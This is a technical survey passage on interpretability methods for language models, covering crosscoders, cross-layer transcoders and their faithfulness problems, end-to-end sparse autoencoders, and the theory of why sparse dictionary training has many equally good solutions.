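$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_{\ell,i} \rVert_2,$$

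where $d_{\ell,i}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. These vectors have no fixed length, because their lengths have to show how strongly a latent is present at each layer. Multiplying each activation by the lengths closes the loophole in which training shrinks the activations and stretches the decoder vectors.

The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors over the layers. An alternative, which Lindsey and colleagues say might seem more natural, concatenates the vectors and penalises their joint length, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_{\ell,i}\rVert^2}$. If a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 at one layer, adding one of length 0.1 at another raises the sum by 10% but the joint length by only 0.5%. Summing therefore pushes weak decoder vectors towards zero, so the remaining ones show which layers a feature belongs to. Summing also keeps the loss comparable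 with the total loss of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, although the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents in the whole model.

The choice also affects whether a crosscoder can find a feature that separate SAEs miss. Suppose a feature has size 0.5 at each of two layers and $\lambda = 1.2$, so that the L1 penalty silences anything smaller than $\lambda/2 = 0.6$. Two separate SAEs both leave the feature out. For a crosscoder with summed lengths, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the amounts that one latent writes at the two layers. The loss is

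$$(0.5-c_1)^2 + (0.5-c_2)^2 + 1.2\,(c_1+c_2),$$

which splits into the same two problems that the SAEs faced, and both amounts are again zero. With the joint length, the last term becomes $1.2\sqrt{c_1^2+c_2^2}$. The two halves of the feature now count as one vector of length $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$, which is above 0.6. The latent turns on and writes a vector of length 0.11, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.489.

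A feature of size $a$ at each of $n$ layers has a joint length of $a\sqrt{n}$, so the advantage grows with the number of layers. The feature that four MLPs each wrote at size 0.25 was missing from all four SAEs because the cut-off was 0.3. Its joint length is 0.5, so a crosscoder with the joint penalty would find it, but one with the summed penalty would not. Reading several layers at once is therefore not enough to recover such features if the penalty still applies to each layer separately. Merging duplicate latents also frees part of the dictionary for other features, an indirect benefit that this calculation leaves out.

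### Anthropic's case for crosscoders

In October 2024 Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. Each crosscoder latent has weights for every layer, so training a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each. To justify that compute, each crosscoder latent must be far more useful than an SAE latent.

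With the same total number of latents, the crosscoders had a much lower loss than the SAEs, which shows that the layers share a lot of structure. But they did worse at equal compute, and with large budgets they needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The comparison is more favourable to crosscoders when we count the latents active across the whole model at a given reconstruction error. A persistent feature counts once in the crosscoder and up to 18 times in the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues found a dramatic advantage for crosscoders by this measure. Part of it follows from the definition, since crosscoders are designed to remove duplicates, but having fewer nodes is still useful to people reading circuit diagrams.

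The team also tried to reduce compute by restricting each latent to a window of adjacent layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved at a fairly steady rate, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. This fits the decoder lengths, which showed that most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, some abruptly and many gradually. The team judged the latents to be about as interpretable as those of SAEs, but only from anecdotal evidence.

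Another drawback of the basic crosscoder for circuit analysis is that its encoder reads every layer. A latent that helps rebuild layer 3 may depend on activations at layer 15, so a diagram made of such latents can't separate causes from effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried a causal version, in which each latent reads one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. To match the full crosscoder's performance, it needed three to four times as many latents but slightly less compute.

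### From transcoders to cross-layer transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders describe which features are present, but the MLPs' nonlinear functions still make it hard to trace how one latent affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of latents that stand in for the MLP's neurons. If an earlier latent has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a later one has encoder vector $e_j$, the earlier latent's direct influence on the later one through the residual stream is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

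A separate transcoder for each layer still duplicates persistent features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a CLT instead, whose latents can also write to later layers. With $x_\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ as the MLP's output there,

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_k.$$

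In an ordinary transcoder, the sum has only the term $k = \ell$. The CLT's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_{\ell,i} \rVert_2\, z_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $D_{\ell,i}$ joins all the decoder vectors of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active latents. Ameisen and colleagues thus use the joint length, which the earlier crosscoder experiments avoided.

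The number of decoder matrices in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the model's depth. A model with 36 layers needs 666 of them, compared with 36 for separate transcoders. Open software has made training more manageable. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They also compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4.

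### Shorter circuit diagrams

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first tested the 18-layer model by replacing all its MLPs with the reconstructions from its largest CLT. The most likely next token stayed the same half the time, on a test set that excluded tokens the model was very sure of.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the CLT's errors back in as separate nodes and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions become the arrows of an attribution graph, which the researchers prune to the nodes that matter most for the output.

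The CLT shortens these graphs by merging repeated latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven steps in which every latent represented Copenhagen. The CLT merged them into latents at layer 1. On one capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Merging also prevents one missing latent in a long chain from stopping the researcher from tracing further back.

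CLT graphs also leave less of the computation unexplained. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through latents, rather than from error nodes. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. On average over a larger set of prompts, switching to the CLT also helped more than any other change of method. Draye and colleagues reached about 0.8 with their open CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

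How much latents write across layers seems to depend on the kind of token. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text, and measured how much each source layer contributed to the reconstruction at each later layer. For tokens that stand for a patch of the image, each layer mostly explained its own output. For the special token that summarises the whole image, contributions came from many layers, but keeping the four most important of the 12 was enough to recover the original accuracy.

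### One sparsity budget for all layers

With JumpReLU, a researcher who wants 360 active latents must find the right $\lambda$ by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute for a CLT. Ordinary TopK avoids this, but it gives an easy layer as many active latents as a hard one.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November, fix only the total. For each token they rank the latents of all layers together by the score

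$$s_{\ell,i} = \max(u_{\ell,i}, 0)\,\lVert D_{\ell,i} \rVert_2,$$

where $u_{\ell,i}$ is the encoder's value before any selection. They keep the $K$ highest, wherever these are. The idea resembles BatchTopK, but the layers of one token share the budget instead of the tokens of a batch, so no threshold has to replace the rule after training.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, using 32,768 latents per layer and a total of 360 active latents per token:

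| Method | Active latents | Variance left unexplained | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The JumpReLU run stayed above its target of 360 because its penalty faded as it approached the target. Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from TopK itself. Sharing the budget reduces the unexplained variance by only about another half a percentage point, though it has a clearer effect on the replacement score.

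With an equal budget of 10 latents per layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. With the shared budget, most layers between 10 and 22 received 12 to 14 latents, and the last layer received fewer than one. This improved 27 layers and made the last nine slightly worse. Each training step also became 2.9 times faster, because fixing the number of active latents let the team skip the inactive decoder rows.

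Layer 3 is an exception to the pattern of harder layers receiving more latents. It is easy to reconstruct but received 13.8 latents, almost as many as the hardest layers. Zhuo and colleagues think this is because an early latent can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The main objection to CLTs, discussed below, also concerns this low penalty.

### Crosscoder latents that depend on two layers

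A crosscoder's latent can span many layers, but training does not ensure that it does. *fmxcoders* tests this on crosscoders for eight middle layers of four language models, with 16,384 latents and an average of 64 active per token. The earlier evidence for cross-layer latents came from the lengths of their decoder vectors. The paper turns those lengths into a score called norm coherence,

$$c^{\mathrm{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_{\ell,i} \rVert_2}{\max_\ell \lVert d_{\ell,i} \rVert_2},$$

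which is 1 if the latent writes to one layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight. A second score, functional coherence, measures what the latent reads. The researchers set the input from one layer to zero, leave the others alone and record how much the latent's activation changes:

$$S_{\ell,i} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c^{\mathrm{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{\ell,i}}{\max_\ell S_{\ell,i}}.$$

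Here $M_\ell$ sets layer $\ell$ to zero and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose zeroing layer 3 changes a latent's activation by 90%, and zeroing any of the other seven layers changes it by 10%. The latent's functional coherence is $(0.9 + 7 \times 0.1)/0.9 \approx 1.8$. If its decoder vector has length 1 at layer 3 and 0.9 at every other layer, its norm coherence is 7.3.

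The paper found roughly this in Pythia-410M. Norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2, so the decoder lengths greatly overstate how many layers a latent depends on.

Low functional coherence isn't necessarily a failure. A feature that persists in the residual stream is visible at every layer, so a crosscoder can detect it at one layer and rebuild it at the other seven. CLTs do this by design. The more serious problem is that the standard crosscoders' latents were less useful for classification than those of SAEs trained with the same settings. The researchers looked for the single latent that best identified each class in six tasks, such as recognising a text's topic or programming language. In three of the four models, the crosscoder's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 13 to 18 points below the SAE's. Its reconstruction error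 was higher than the SAE's in all four models, and about twice as high in Gemma 2 2B.

These errors come from a different kind of comparison than Anthropic's results, which they seem to contradict. Lindsey and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same total number of latents. Here, an SAE with the same settings as the crosscoder can use its whole dictionary for one layer, while the crosscoder must cover eight layers with its dictionary.

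### Shared factors and hidden layers

*fmxcoders* proposes two changes, and gives the resulting crosscoder the same name as the paper. The first ties the layers' weights together. In a standard crosscoder, a latent's encoder vectors at different layers are independent parameters. The simpler of the paper's two alternatives writes every encoder weight as

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r},$$

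where $j$ is a coordinate of the activation vector, $i$ a latent and $\ell$ a layer. Each term $r$ combines a direction ($W$) with a pattern over the layers ($V$), and $U$ determines how much each latent uses it. The decoder has the same structure. All latents thus draw on a common stock of directions and layer patterns, and a training step that improves one pattern affects every latent that uses it. The main results come from a more flexible version, in which the effect of a layer pattern can vary from latent to latent. The researchers chose $R$ and its counterparts so that the total number of parameters stayed the same.

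The second change hides layers at random during training. For each token, each of the eight layers has a 5% chance of being set to zero at the input, so about a third of tokens lose at least one layer. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours latents that read several.

| Model | F1, SAE | F1, crosscoder | F1, shared factors | F1, factors and hiding | Semantic latents, crosscoder | Semantic latents, factors and hiding |
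|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

The semantic latents are those that a language model classified as representing a concept rather than a surface pattern, based on the tokens on which they fired most strongly. The reconstruction error was also 25–50% lower than the standard crosscoder's, but in Gemma 2 2B it was still higher than the SAE's.

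Sharing factors alone gives the best F1 scores but leaves functional coherence at about 2. Coherence roughly doubles only when the researchers also hide layers, and F1 then falls by 4 to 9 points. So the dictionaries that were best at finding recognisable classes were not the ones whose latents depended on the most layers. If narrow dependence were the main reason standard crosscoders do badly, one would expect the two scores to rise together.

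Within one dictionary, though, a latent's coherence is related to what it detects. The most coherent latents in Gemma 2 2B include detectors for verbs of advocacy, US states and cities, and supernatural beings, while the least coherent include detectors for digits and closing brackets. This could mean that abstract features involve more layers. But hiding layers also rewards any latent that can read the same information in several places, so a high score may show only that a feature persists. The researchers trained each variant once per model, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

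### Circuits that skip a step

Critics of CLTs instead complain that latents can span too many layers. In an informal note, Olah (2025) calls the general concern mechanistic faithfulness. A sparse replacement for part of a model can produce the right output by a different mechanism, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network whose mechanism they knew, because they set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP has four neurons,

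$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Of the four neurons in the first MLP, one of the first two outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the last two outputs 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second MLP has a single neuron that adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if both pairs differ. Both steps are necessary, and the network can't produce an answer if the second-layer neuron is removed.

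Per-layer transcoders trained on this network recovered both steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reconstructed everything perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four cancelled the wrong values when a pair did not differ. A circuit diagram based on this CLT would show the inputs causing the answer directly, with no intermediate step.

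Lange and colleagues trace this to the penalty. Suppose a first-layer latent writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the next layer, the joint length rises to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while using a separate second-layer latent would bring the total to 2. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty. Under TopK it adds no penalty at all, because only the number of active latents counts. If the penalty summed the lengths across layers, it would be 2 for both solutions.

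Penalizing the joint length allowed the crosscoder in the worked example at the start of this section to pick up a weak feature shared by two layers. In a CLT, the same reduction in penalty favors skipping a step over showing it. Reconstruction alone does not distinguish two layers writing one feature in parallel from one layer using the other's result.

### How far the objection reaches

The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and found more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from latents in the first two layers, while in graphs built with per-layer transcoders, the influence accumulated evenly with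 depth.

They also compared how per-layer transcoders and the CLT explained one behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer transcoders, the researchers found a group of latents for lists of present-tense verbs that contributed to this prediction. The group also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". They found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

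One reply is that the toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impossible for anything as varied as language. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that Gemma might really be using a memorised shortcut that the per-layer transcoders obscure. The licence example could also mean only that this CLT failed to learn one feature, which happens with every dictionary.

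Another reply is that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions. On this view, the test is to give the toy network inputs it never saw in training, such as numbers other than $+1$ and $-1$, and see whether the CLT fails where the per-layer transcoders succeed. Lange and colleagues want more than correct predictions, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons or recalls needs to know which method the model uses.

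The results of Zhuo and colleagues only partly support the objection. Their CLT also assigns more latents to early layers than difficulty would suggest, and it reconstructs the last layers largely with latents from earlier ones. But it assigns the most latents to the middle layers, so it doesn't push most of the computation into the first layer or two.

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a milder case in their own graphs. With per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph was shorter and showed none of this reinforcement, so it is wrong if the model really works that way.

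They also tested faithfulness more generally by changing activations in both the model and the version built from the CLT, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably with every further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than for long-range ones, which is a limitation for a method whose main attraction is that it connects distant layers.

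Circuits are hard to check by removing their latents one at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT latent had no effect in most cases. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the latents. A latent with no effect by itself may still belong to the circuit, so removing latents individually can't rule it out.

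Blocking the transfer of information between two layers is a better test of a suspected shortcut. This should do little harm if both layers write the same feature in parallel, but the behaviour should break down if the second layer depends on the first one's result.

Lange and colleagues suggest several repairs but haven't tested them systematically. They consider summing the decoder lengths most promising, because it removes the discount for skipping a step. One researcher tried this informally on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. Summing the lengths also brings back the problem from the worked example, in which weak features shared by several layers don't activate. Another option, letting latents write only to the next few layers, say five, would rule out the longest jumps and greatly reduce the compute needed for training,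 but steps within the window could still disappear. Olah considers a change to the training target called Jacobian matching, which would require the replacement to match the original's response to small changes in its input as well as its output.

### Training on the effect at later layers

A dictionary can also stay at one layer and learn from what happens after it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that ordinary SAEs spend latents on directions that help reconstruct the activations but make little difference to the model. Their end-to-end SAE ignores reconstruction at its own layer. They insert its output into the model, let the remaining layers run, and minimise

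$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term measures how far the model's predictions $\hat{y}$ with the SAE inserted differ from its original predictions $y$. Only the SAE's weights change during training.

This leaves the SAE free to produce the right prediction by an unusual route through the later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an extra term that keeps the activations at all later layers close to their original values:

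$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a_k \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ the number of layers, and $a_k$ and $\hat{a}_k$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token, compared with 28 for the end-to-end SAE and 37 for the version with the extra term. All three harmed the model's predictions to a similar degree. In total, the ordinary SAE used 26,000 latents, the end-to-end SAE 22,000, and the version with the extra term 15,000. The two end-to-end versions took two to three and a half times as long to train as the ordinary SAE. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably close the gap.

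The version with the extra term also learned directions that were very different from any in the ordinary SAE. These may be features that matter to later layers but that reconstructing one layer misses. But the method can't show where such a feature came from, because its latents still read a single layer. If several MLPs wrote the feature, the SAE finds only their combined result.

### What happens with a different seed

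Braun and colleagues also retrained each type of SAE with another seed and compared each decoder vector with its nearest neighbour in the other run. The ordinary SAEs and those with the extra term learned similar directions in both runs, but the purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Apparently, many sets of directions can produce the same predictions in different ways, and the set that training finds depends on where it starts. Another researcher later found that the encoder vectors and the tokens on which the latents fired also differed between seeds, so the runs had not simply learned the same detectors with different outputs.

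Requiring the later activations to match removed most of that freedom. This suggests that a loss involving several layers can make dictionaries more reproducible if it restricts what happens inside the model, and less so if it depends only on the final output. The evidence comes from one small model. Braun and colleagues also compared whole distributions of similarities, so "similar" here doesn't correspond to a percentage of shared latents like the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B.

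There seem to be few if any published comparisons between seeds for crosscoders or CLTs. Crosscoders could be more consistent between seeds than SAEs, because a crosscoder's latent must fit several layers with a single activation, which constrains it more than fitting one layer would. But *fmxcoders* points out that the standard loss doesn't determine how a latent divides its dependence among layers that carry nearly the same information. Two runs could then find the same feature but read it from different layers.

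Such a comparison would also need its own rule for deciding when two latents match. Joining each latent's decoder vectors across layers and taking one cosine similarity would give more weight to the layers where the vectors are longest. Comparing layer by layer could show that two latents match at layer 5 but not at layer 12. Encoder vectors would need a separate comparison, since two latents can have the same decoder vectors but different encoder vectors.

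Crosscoders group latents across layers during training. But like SAEs, they start from random weights, and some of the theorems about why SAE training has many solutions also apply to crosscoders.

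## Why the training problem has many solutions

Training an SAE starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss. The loss has many points where training can stop, and several of them can be equally good, so runs with different seeds can end at different solutions.

### Four reasons why two runs can differ

Some differences between runs are harmless, such as the order of the latents. With ReLU, doubling a latent's encoder vector and bias and halving its decoder vector also leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With TopK, the same rescaling can change the reconstruction, because a latent with a larger activation may be kept in place of another. Older dictionary-learning methods allow negative activations, so flipping the signs of a dictionary vector and its activation leaves their product unchanged. Standard SAEs lack this symmetry because their activations are never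 negative. Matching latents by cosine similarity removes differences in order and scale.

Runs can also differ because training stops at a solution that is worse than the best possible one. Better optimisation can help, such as using better starting weights, restarting dead latents, or training several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss.

Two dictionaries can also have the same loss even though only one contains the true features. Minimising the loss more effectively cannot identify the correct one, so the remedy is to change the loss, restrict the dictionary or add outside information.

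Finally, the data may not favour any particular directions. If activations lie in a plane, four latents can reconstruct every point exactly when their encoder and decoder vectors are $u$, $v$, $-u$ and $-v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. They still can after any rotation of all four vectors together. If $u$ and $v$ are the true features and only one is active at a time, the original dictionary needs one latent per input and a rotated one needs two, so favouring sparsity during training selects the right dictionary. But if the data form a round Gaussian cloud, which is the same in every direction, all the rotated dictionaries are equally sparse on average, and there are no right directions for any training method to find.

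*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) mentions a related requirement in independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. Its uniqueness results assume that the signals are not Gaussian. If the data form a round cloud in a plane, a researcher can only report the plane or choose directions within it by convention. Gerasimov and colleagues have looked for shared subspaces of this kind in real models.

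| Why the runs differ | Losses of the two runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale of the latents | Equal | Match the latents and normalise them |
| Training stopped at a worse solution | Usually unequal | Better optimisation |
| Several dictionaries fit equally well | Equal | A different loss, constraints or outside information |
| The data favour no directions | Equal | None, except to compare subspaces |

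Equal losses don't prove that both runs found the best solution, since they may have stopped at different solutions that are equally poor.

### Convex, non-convex and biconvex problems

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Descent on such a function can't get stuck above the lowest value. The loss of even the smallest autoencoder is not convex. Suppose the input is always the number 1, the encoder multiplies it by $a$ and the decoder multiplies the result by $b$. The loss is

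$$L(a,b) = (1-ab)^2.$$

The loss is zero at $a=2$, $b=0.5$ and at $a=0.5$, $b=2$. A convex function that is zero at both points cannot be above zero halfway between them, at $a=b=1.25$. The loss there is 0.32, so it is not convex.

If we hold $b$ at 0.5, however, the loss becomes $(1-0.5a)^2$, a parabola with its lowest point at $a=2$. The same happens if we hold $a$ fixed and vary $b$. A function is called biconvex if it is convex in each of two sets of variables while the other stays fixed.

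All the points with $ab=1$ have zero loss. They differ only in scale, and fixing $b=1$ leaves just one of them, $a=1$. At $a=b=0$ the loss is 1, and changing either weight alone has no effect because the product stays zero. A point where changing either set of variables alone can't lower the loss is called a partial minimum. Descent doesn't necessarily get stuck at a partial minimum. Here, raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98, so a small random push is enough for descent to move on.

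### The loss when features are very sparse

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which the losses of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all have this structure, at least approximately. The theory assumes that an activation vector is a sum of unit-length feature directions with nonnegative weights, and that features occur independently and very rarely. It leaves out the biases and any L1 penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

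If two features almost never occur together, this loss is close to

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{i} m_i\,\lVert r_i - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,w_i)\rVert_2^2.$$

$w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the input, and $r_i$ is its direction in the vector the model must produce. For an SAE, these directions are the same. The weight $m_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ occurs alone, times its average squared strength. Each term measures how well the model reproduces one feature when that feature occurs alone.

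Tang and colleagues use the term "activation pattern" for which features switch on which latents. As long as the pattern stays the same, each active latent's activation is a linear function of its encoder vector. The reconstruction multiplies these activations by decoder vectors, just as the small example multiplied $a$ by $b$. The approximate loss is therefore biconvex, meaning that it is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed. When a latent starts or stops responding to a feature, the pattern changes and a different biconvex piece of the loss applies. Even with two features and two latents, there are 16 conceivable patterns.

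The approximation is good only for features much rarer than those SAEs usually handle. Its error is at most $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $n$ is the number of features, $1-S$ is the largest share of inputs on which any one feature is active, and $C$ is the largest squared reconstruction error. The theorem allows $1-S$ to be as large as $1/n$, but at that limit the bound equals $C$ and gives no information. If every feature is ten times rarer, the bound falls to $C/100$, but about 90% of inputs contain no features, whereas real SAEs often use dozens of latents per token. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be much weaker at realistic levels of sparsity.

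### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

The approximate loss is zero exactly when the model reproduces every feature that occurs alone. Any number of latents can combine to reproduce a feature, and none of them has to point along one. The rotated dictionary in the plane meets this condition. After a 45-degree rotation, two latents with activations of 0.71 each reconstruct $u$ exactly, and another pair reconstructs $v$, although every decoder vector is 45 degrees from the nearest feature. Tang's team found the same thing in an artificial example with four known features, where the loss was close to zero but the learned directions did not match the true ones.

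The true directions can even have a higher loss than the rotated dictionary. Suppose two features are 60 degrees apart, and a ReLU SAE without biases uses their directions for both encoder and decoder. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its latent activates at 1, but the other latent also activates at $\cos 60° = 0.5$. This adds half of the second feature to the output, for a squared error of 0.25 that the rotated dictionary doesn't have.

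Sparsity can break these ties, but the theorem omits one of the usual ways of enforcing it. An L1 penalty would favor the true dictionary, which has a total activation of 1 per feature, over the rotated one, which has 1.41. TopK with $k=1$ would rule out the rotated solution.

Results from Tang and colleagues' benchmark suggest that training does not necessarily find the bad solutions with zero loss, at least on data this simple. The benchmark has 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some encoder vector had a similarity above 0.95 to it. A TopK SAE recovered all the features with 32 active latents, 94% with 64 and 87% with 128. ReLU SAEs recovered none. In the main comparison, a TopK SAE recovered 85%, a crosscoder 56% and a transcoder 24%. The team's remedy for bad solutions, feature anchoring,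 ties some latents to known directions.

### Two features and one live latent

Tang and colleagues also argue that training can stop at partial minima in which a latent mixes several features. Their example has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur together and have equal weight, $m_1=m_2=1$. The SAE has two latents and lets at most one fire per input. Its weights are

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0\\ 1/2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

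The first latent has an activation of 1 for either feature, and the second is dead. The output is therefore always $(0.5, 0.5)$. The error is $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the first feature and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for the second, each with a squared length of 0.5. These add up to a loss of 1, although giving each feature its own latent would bring the loss to 0.

The point is a partial minimum because no change to the decoder alone, and no small change to the encoder alone, lowers the loss. The two errors cancel, so $(0.5,0.5)$ is already the best single output the decoder can give for both inputs. A small change to the encoder could only make the output longer or shorter for each feature, which doesn't help because both errors are perpendicular to the output.

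However, descent need not stay there. With one live latent, the SAE multiplies its input by the matrix $vw^\top$, where $w$ is the live encoder vector and $v$ its decoder vector. Perfect reconstruction would require the identity matrix $I$, which has rank two, while $vw^\top$ has rank one. For any unit vector $q$ that points along one of the features or between them, choosing $v=w=q$ gives

$$\lVert I - qq^\top\rVert_F^2 = 1.$$

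In the example, $q$ points halfway between the features. If $q$ turns towards the first feature, the loss stays at 1 up to the point where the live latent responds to that feature alone. The solution is therefore one of a continuous range of equally good solutions, and small random steps can move it along that range.

Separating the features in this way doesn't lower the loss, because the second feature still has no latent. With only one live latent, the loss can't fall below 1. The dead latent keeps the loss high. Its encoder vector is zero, so it never fires and receives no gradient. Restarting it in a direction that responds to the second feature would let training continue.

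The mixed solution also depends on the two features having exactly equal weight. Let the live latent respond to them with activations $a$ and $b$. For a given decoder vector $v$, the best activations satisfy $a/b = v_1/v_2$. For given activations, the best decoder vector satisfies

$$\frac{v_1}{v_2} = \frac{m_1\,a}{m_2\,b}.$$

Both can hold only if $m_1=m_2$. If the first feature has twice the weight, each round of updating the decoder and then the encoder doubles $a/b$, and the latent becomes a detector for the first feature.

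This is a problem for the general theorem. The theorem states that a partial minimum exists for every pattern in which each feature switches on exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features, provided an encoder can produce the pattern. The proof shows that the encoder's gradient vanishes along the encoder vector, but not in other directions. With unequal weights, the two-feature example has no partial minimum of this kind. How common mixed partial minima are in practice therefore remains open.

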